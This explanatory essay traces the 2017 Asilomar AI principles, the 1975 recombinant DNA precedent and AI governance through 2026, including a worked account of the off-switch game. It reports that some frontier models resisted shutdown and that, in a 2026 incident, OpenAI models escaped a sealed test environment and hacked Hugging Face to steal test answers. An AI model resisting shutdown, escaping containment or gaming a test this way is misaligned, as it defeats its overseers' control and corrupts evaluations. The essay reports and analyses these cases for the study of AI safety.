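Most of the economists at the conference seemed convinced that technology was already causing unemployment. Alexander quoted a draft paper on industrial robots by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which estimated that each additional robot eliminated about seven jobs and that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 1.2 to 1.6%. When Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published the paper in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020, they still found that robots reduced employment and wages, but their estimate of the wage reduction had fallen to 0.42%.

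A friend warned Alexander that economists who go to AI conferences might be a biased sample, so he checked a standing panel of prominent economists, who were less certain but leaned the same way. He could not easily have checked his first point the same way, because Grace and colleagues did not publish the 2016 survey until May 2017.

One economist compared workers to horses. Stirrups and railways increased the number of horses, but cars reduced it. For workers, earlier inventions might have been like the stirrup, while AI would be like the car. Several readers of Slate Star Codex objected that horses were tools, and that the people who handled them had found other work. Many at the conference hoped to retrain truck drivers as programmers. Alexander wanted to ask how that would work when 30–50% of children fail high school algebra, but the panel had moved on by the time he looked up the figure.

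### Why an unsure AI might accept being switched off

The technical idea that most impressed Alexander started from inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer chooses a goal and rewards the system for getting closer to it. In the inverse version, the system watches behaviour and works out the goal. For example, if a program keeps hitting the same spot, the system can infer that the program is probably aiming there. People cannot write down their ethics very clearly, so an AI might learn them better by watching what people do. Alexander saw two difficulties: people often act against their values, and they may not have consistent preferences for a machine to find.

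An AI that learned in this way would know that it did not fully understand what people wanted. Alexander reported that such an AI would not naturally resist being switched off. This contradicts the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on, because it cannot achieve the goal otherwise. But if the machine's goal is to serve people and it is unsure how, a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it is making a mistake.

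Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues had worked this out mathematically two months before the conference in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), partly with FLI funding. In their model, a robot is considering an action but does not know the action's value *U* to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the robot defers to a human who knows the true value, the human allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6 on average.

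In general, deferring to such a human is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), while deciding alone is worth the larger of 0 and the average of *U*. The first is never smaller than the second, and it is larger whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

The result depends on the human choosing well. The last column below shows what happens if the human makes the wrong choice one time in five.

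| What the robot believes | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a human who is always right | Defer to a human who is wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | −2 | 0 | +6 | +3.2 |
| 90% chance of +10, 10% of −20 | +7 | 0 | +9 | +6.8 |
| Certain of +10 | +10 | 0 | +10 | +8 |

In the first row, the robot should defer even to the fallible human. In the second it does slightly better by ignoring the human and acting at once, and in the third clearly better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler does not. Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. The model also treats the human's decision as the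 robot's only source of information. If there were others, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

Later work has mostly been about these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of belief and human error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) dropped the assumption that the human sees everything the robot sees, since even a perfectly rational person can press the switch at the wrong moment for lack of information. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic problem that the robot must already be trying to serve the human, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

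Some researchers have therefore looked for designs that do not rely on uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for agents that have no preference between running for a shorter time and a longer one. Researchers still disagree even about what the goal should be. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the right response to a shutdown request may depend on the circumstances.

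The problem is no longer purely theoretical. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites a journal article by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which some frontier language models resisted shutdown when they had unfinished tasks, which is close to what Omohundro expected. The technical people at Asilomar had told Alexander that building uncertainty into AI would mean rethinking reinforcement learning from the ground up. He took this as a reason to study such ideas early, which has proved to be good advice.

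### Opacity, arms races and platitudes

Speakers at the conference kept returning to how hard it is for a human with an off switch to know when to press it. Most machine-learning systems cannot give reasons for their choices, and people cannot find the reasons by inspecting the system's internal connections. Alexander imagined a prisoner who asks why he was denied parole and learns that nobody can ever find out. The stakes would be higher with a superintelligence, which might behave well only until people gave it more power. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2023, and 61% thought it unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a typical advanced system's choices.

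Two of Alexander's ten points are lighter. AlphaGo was winning with moves human masters had dismissed centuries ago, and he wondered whether experts in other fields had also missed large areas of possibility. He also reported a few mentions of a group for the ethical treatment of reinforcement learners, but could not tell whether anyone was serious.

His ninth point was about arms races. If two teams are close to superintelligence and the first to finish gains a huge advantage, both will probably skip the safety tests. Alexander concluded that countries needed regulation at home and cooperation abroad. But the participants were mostly Americans and Europeans, and they realised they lacked similar contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia. He asked readers with such contacts to write to him. The problem has since become more pressing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the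 AI race* (2026) reports the Trump administration's reason for not pausing: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Alexander was least impressed by the principles. He called most of them "generic platitudes" and was reminded of people in sensory deprivation tanks, who start to hallucinate because they have nothing to perceive. Some participants rolled their eyes at the exercise, while others became very emotional. His table had a calm and useful discussion, but his girlfriend told him other tables "did everything short of come to blows".

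Alexander did not connect this with his first point, but the two fit together. Nearly everyone can easily support a bland principle, and the organisers needed near-unanimous support if they wanted to show that the subject was respectable. More specific principles would have shown more about what the participants believed, but fewer would have passed.

### Readers bring up 1975

Alexander does not mention the 1975 conference, but the first of the 480 comments under his post is about it. The commenter wrote that the biologists had banned several techniques that are now routine, that the danger was "basically null", and that the meeting put on a good show for the public but only delayed science in a few areas. The AI conference seemed better to the commenter because it was more an exchange of ideas than a restriction on research.

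Another reader added a joke by Sydney Brenner, who had done much to get the rules agreed in 1975. Brenner later mocked the NIH guidelines because they graded DNA by how dangerous its source was. He wrote that taking this seriously would mean stricter containment for lion DNA than for cat DNA.

Others defended the biologists. One pointed out how little anyone in 1975 knew about what particular genes did, and compared the biologists to people in a dark room with something explosive on the desk. Another thought it unfair to treat "looks like it was ok after all" as an argument against having been careful. A third, who seemed to work in DNA synthesis, said the techniques were still not entirely routine, because researchers who order DNA resembling that of dangerous pathogens have to explain their purpose to the local FBI agent.

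The defenders have the better argument about the decision to pause. Nobody knew in 1974 that the experiments were harmless, and people found out largely by doing them under containment. The first commenter also overstated the restrictions, since the conference had deferred those experiments rather than banning them permanently.

Ignorance justifies some caution, but it does not establish how much or for how long. Brenner's joke is a fair criticism of rules that used a crude measure of danger. The best answer is Baltimore's point that scientists could loosen the rules as they learned more. The commenter was right that the AI researchers had restricted nothing. They avoided the burdens of the 1975 rules, but they also had no experiments under containment from which to learn whether their fears were justified.

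## What became of the principles and the precedent, 2018 to 2026

The Asilomar AI Principles are still open for signature. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) shows 5,720 names, but the list seems to have stopped growing by the middle of 2023. In June of that year, a member of the California Assembly introduced a resolution supporting the principles. *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), the AGORA database's copy of the resolution, lists 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other signers, which gives the same total of 5,720. The resolution describes the 3,923 as "leaders in government, industry, and academia", although FLI lets anybody sign.

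### Two California resolutions

California had already endorsed the principles on 30 August 2018, when its Legislature adopted *ACR 215*, a resolution by Assemblyman Kevin Kiley, with no votes against. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called this legislation in its announcement, *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), but a concurrent resolution only records the opinion of the two chambers. In the resolution, the Legislature "expresses its support" for the principles as guiding values for AI development and public policy. The resolution required nothing of agencies or companies, and FLI acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

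The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) describes the 2023 resolution, ACR 96, as "virtually identical" to the 2018 one. The Assembly adopted ACR 96 by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August. The legislative history in Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) ends nine days later, when the Senate referred the resolution to the Judiciary Committee, and shows no Senate vote. AGORA labels the resolution as enacted in November 2024, but the vote-by-vote history is better evidence. Apparently only the Assembly endorsed the principles in 2023, whereas the whole Legislature had done so in 2018. Neither resolution had any legal force.

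The politicians also read the principles differently. Kiley said the endorsement would help reinforce California's "competitive edge" in AI. Five years later the committee's analysis described the same principles as putting people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, though none of the 23 mentions profits. The committee listed no organisation that had registered support or opposition, and lobbyists had little reason to register because the text imposed no obligations.

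### The pause came last

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to give laboratories and independent experts time to work out safety protocols. Blue and Hogan show that FLI used the principles to support its request, calling them "widely-endorsed", quoting the one about planning for advanced AI with care and resources to match its importance, and complaining that nobody was doing this. The letter drew 31,810 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused training.

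An essay excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) made the comparison with biology, calling the 1974 letter a first in the history of science and remarking that it had now "happened again". The essay argued that in both cases a fairly specific worry soon came to represent all sorts of political and even spiritual ones.

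But the biologists' moratorium came first and led to a meeting and then to funding rules, all within two years. FLI asked for a pause six years after the meeting that produced the principles and that might have settled the terms of a pause.

Another difference is that several of the biologists who signed the 1974 letter were giving up their own experiments, while FLI was an outside organisation asking companies to give up theirs. FLI's request was about as clear as the biologists', with a threshold and a minimum length for the pause, so vagueness doesn't explain why it failed.

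Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues criticized the letter for the opposite reason. They replied that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the technology could do and moved responsibility away from the companies that built it. The charge of exaggeration is much less convincing now, but the point about responsibility is still sound, since a company remains answerable for what its systems do, however capable they become.

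### Does the Asilomar model serve industry?

Besides criticizing the guest list, Blue and Hogan object more broadly that the Asilomar model lets the people who build a technology decide which risks matter and draft the first rules, while everybody else can only react. They follow Benjamin Hurlbut, who argues that citizens should help decide what a technology is for, not just hear from experts whether it is safe. Senator Edward Kennedy made a similar complaint about the biologists in 1975, which Stilgoe (2023) quotes: "they were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

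According to Blue and Hogan, FLI's version of the model restricted public engagement, strengthened industry's control over how society governs AI, and promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now. Their attendance figure is several times too high, but the error doesn't weaken their argument, since a smaller invited group, if anything, makes the exclusion worse.

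FLI's later conduct fits poorly with the claim that it was trying to shield AI companies from regulation. In October 2023 FLI and the campaign group Encode Justice published a joint letter on AI licensing that asked for three specific US policies. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. FLI's head of US policy welcomed it in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (2025). In February 2026 Tegmark said that people's safety and rights must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy".

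It is more plausible that the principles themselves held regulation back. Research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI endorsed them without having to change anything. Stilgoe thought the 2017 conference more inclusive than the one in 1975, but called its principles "weak and speculative" and judged that such principles had done little to make AI more ethical. But this does not show that they held regulation back. Blue and Hogan name no legislator who did less because of the principles, and the California Legislature, which endorsed them in 2018, later passed SB 53.

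Their claim about the public is better supported. The Future of Life Institute has since commissioned polls, and its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely US voters backed human oversight of AI. But the respondents were choosing between pairs of ready-made statements, so they could only approve or reject an agenda that somebody else had written.

FLI has addressed present harms as well as long-term risks. In 2026 it began working with Florida's state agencies on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

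### Fifty years after 1975

In February 2025 more than 300 people came to Asilomar for a four-day anniversary meeting, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". Clark (2025) reports in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that the organisers invited a wider range of people than in 1975. Regulators, social scientists, entrepreneurs and artists joined the biologists, along with 60 younger participants the organisers called "next-generation leaders".

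The historian Luis Campos, a lead organiser, opened by saying that some people remember the 1975 conference as a model of responsibility, some as a needless disruption of science, and some as an elitist attempt to escape regulation. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) had argued a few weeks earlier that the 1975 conference's real legacy was its approach to self-regulation rather than any particular rule.

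AI was one of the meeting's five themes, but participants discussed it as a tool for biologists rather than a technology to govern in its own right. Todd Treangen and Vicky Yao, computational biologists from Rice University, led discussions on questions such as who should have access to biological data. AI can speed up the analysis of pathogen DNA, which helps researchers understand diseases but might also help someone misuse the pathogens. The participants also discussed biological weapons, a topic Baltimore had ruled out of order in 1975.

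The organisers of the 2025 meeting asked for "entreaties" rather than another set of general rules. Participants could revise and sign these statements after the meeting, and the organisers would publish any that at least 30 of them supported. That is less than a tenth of those present, whereas FLI had required 90% in 2017. The lower threshold let people who disagreed publish competing statements instead of keeping only what nearly all of them could accept.

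The meeting suggested that 1975 would be hard to repeat. One participant accepted that it could not be as comprehensive as the original, and expected to discuss safeguards for technologies that "barely exist right now" (Greenfieldboyce, 2025). John Marken of Caltech gave the example of bacteria that would live in concrete and repair its cracks. The 1975 rules centered on containment, which is not much use for an organism that people intend to release.

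Clark found that discussions of such releases produced more support for an inclusive process than for clear regulatory lines, and that some participants were frustrated. Participants agreed more easily on weapons and on "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria. Even the critical newsletter Biosafety Now, in *Spineless again*, reported broad support for red lines on both, though it called mirror life an easy target because leading researchers had already warned against it.

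More than 100 experts returned to the site in April 2026, this time openly invoking its history, to discuss how AI might affect nuclear and biological weapons. They launched a new "Asilomar Process". In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (2026), Herzog, Berke and colleagues called the setting fitting and argued that companies could not manage these risks alone. Developers may be the first to notice a dangerous capability, but weapons experts are needed to judge whether the danger is real, and companies have often stopped short of restricting models that make money. The group produced seven principles and proposed a permanent forum where developers and outside experts would decide together what needs limits.

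### Companies that cannot slow down alone

The fifth of the 2017 principles, Race Avoidance, asked AI teams to cooperate so that nobody cut corners on safety. By 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was instead calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". FLI counts more than 106,000 signatures to the call. Like the biologists in 1974, FLI wanted a halt until people understood the hazard better, but the biologists could halt their own work, whereas FLI's ban would require governments to act.

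In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the internet. The models had then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause is a little like Berg's decision in 1971 to put off his experiment, except that Berg acted before anything had escaped.

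OpenAI's safety policy also somewhat resembles the graded rules of 1975. The company has pledged to stop development at the highest risk level, "critical", until it has better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident might have reached that level, but Nolan reports that OpenAI had not confirmed it. OpenAI wrote its own levels and decides which one applies, whereas a biologist in 1976 could look up the required precautions in rules that NIH had issued.

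A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking for government help to build tools for slowing AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By one tally from the first day, 546 Anthropic employees had signed, about 10% of its staff, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. The signers wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and they wanted an international effort to build the tools.

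This appeal has more in common with the 1974 letter than any other AI appeal since 2017. In both cases, the signers were worried about their own work and spoke up before anyone could say how large the danger was. But the biologists stopped their work, while the AI employees only asked for the means to slow down later. Nate Soares of MIRI accused them of "softpedaling", and said that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but defended it because a blunter letter would have had fewer signers. FLI had also accepted ambiguous wording in 2017 to get more signers.

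Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, asked whether AI leaders could follow the geneticists' example, and described the obstacle as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. Axios called it a prisoner's dilemma. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose each of two companies values the outcome at 3 if both slow down and at 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company then does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1), so both race and end up with 2.

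With a penalty of 2 for racing, both companies do better by slowing down. If the other company slows down, racing brings 2 and slowing down brings 3. If the other company races, racing brings 0 and slowing down brings 1. NIH's threat to withdraw grants was a penalty of this kind, but it would mean little to a company funded by investors. Somebody must also be able to detect racing, which is why the companies want a neutral way to verify a slowdown. The biologists kept their moratorium for months without a penalty, so they were probably less tempted to race.

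Cooperation between companies also carries a legal risk that university biologists did not face. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the letter, warned that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust issues. The US government had already imposed delays. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a third model. These measures restricted access to finished models and came with few published rules.

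Dario Amodei went further than the employees' letter, which he had signed. Earlier in the year, *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan is closer to the 1975 rules than to the 1974 letter because it would let work continue under conditions, but it would give the government more power than NIH ever had over recombinant DNA.

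The US government has so far chosen something weaker. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the arrangement a "self-regulatory framework".

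| | Would the signers or authors have to change their own work? | Has it stopped any work? | Does it match precautions to risks? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists' letter, 1974 | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| 1975 rules, as NIH issued them in 1976 | Yes | Only the most dangerous experiments | Yes | Loss of funding |
| FLI's pause letter, 2023 | Mostly not | No | No | None |
| FLI's call for a prohibition, 2025 | Mostly not | No | No | None unless governments pass a ban |
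| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Yes, if a slowdown came | No | No | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes | No | Each company sets its own standards | None |
| Amodei's proposals, November 2026 | Yes | No, not law | Partly | Government could block training |

On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The controls include ones to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", as The Jerusalem Post reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards in place, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

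These commitments are easier to check than anything in the Asilomar AI Principles, because the test is whether a company has an auditor on December 31. It is less clear what the auditors will achieve. The companies choose the auditors and write the minimum standards, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.
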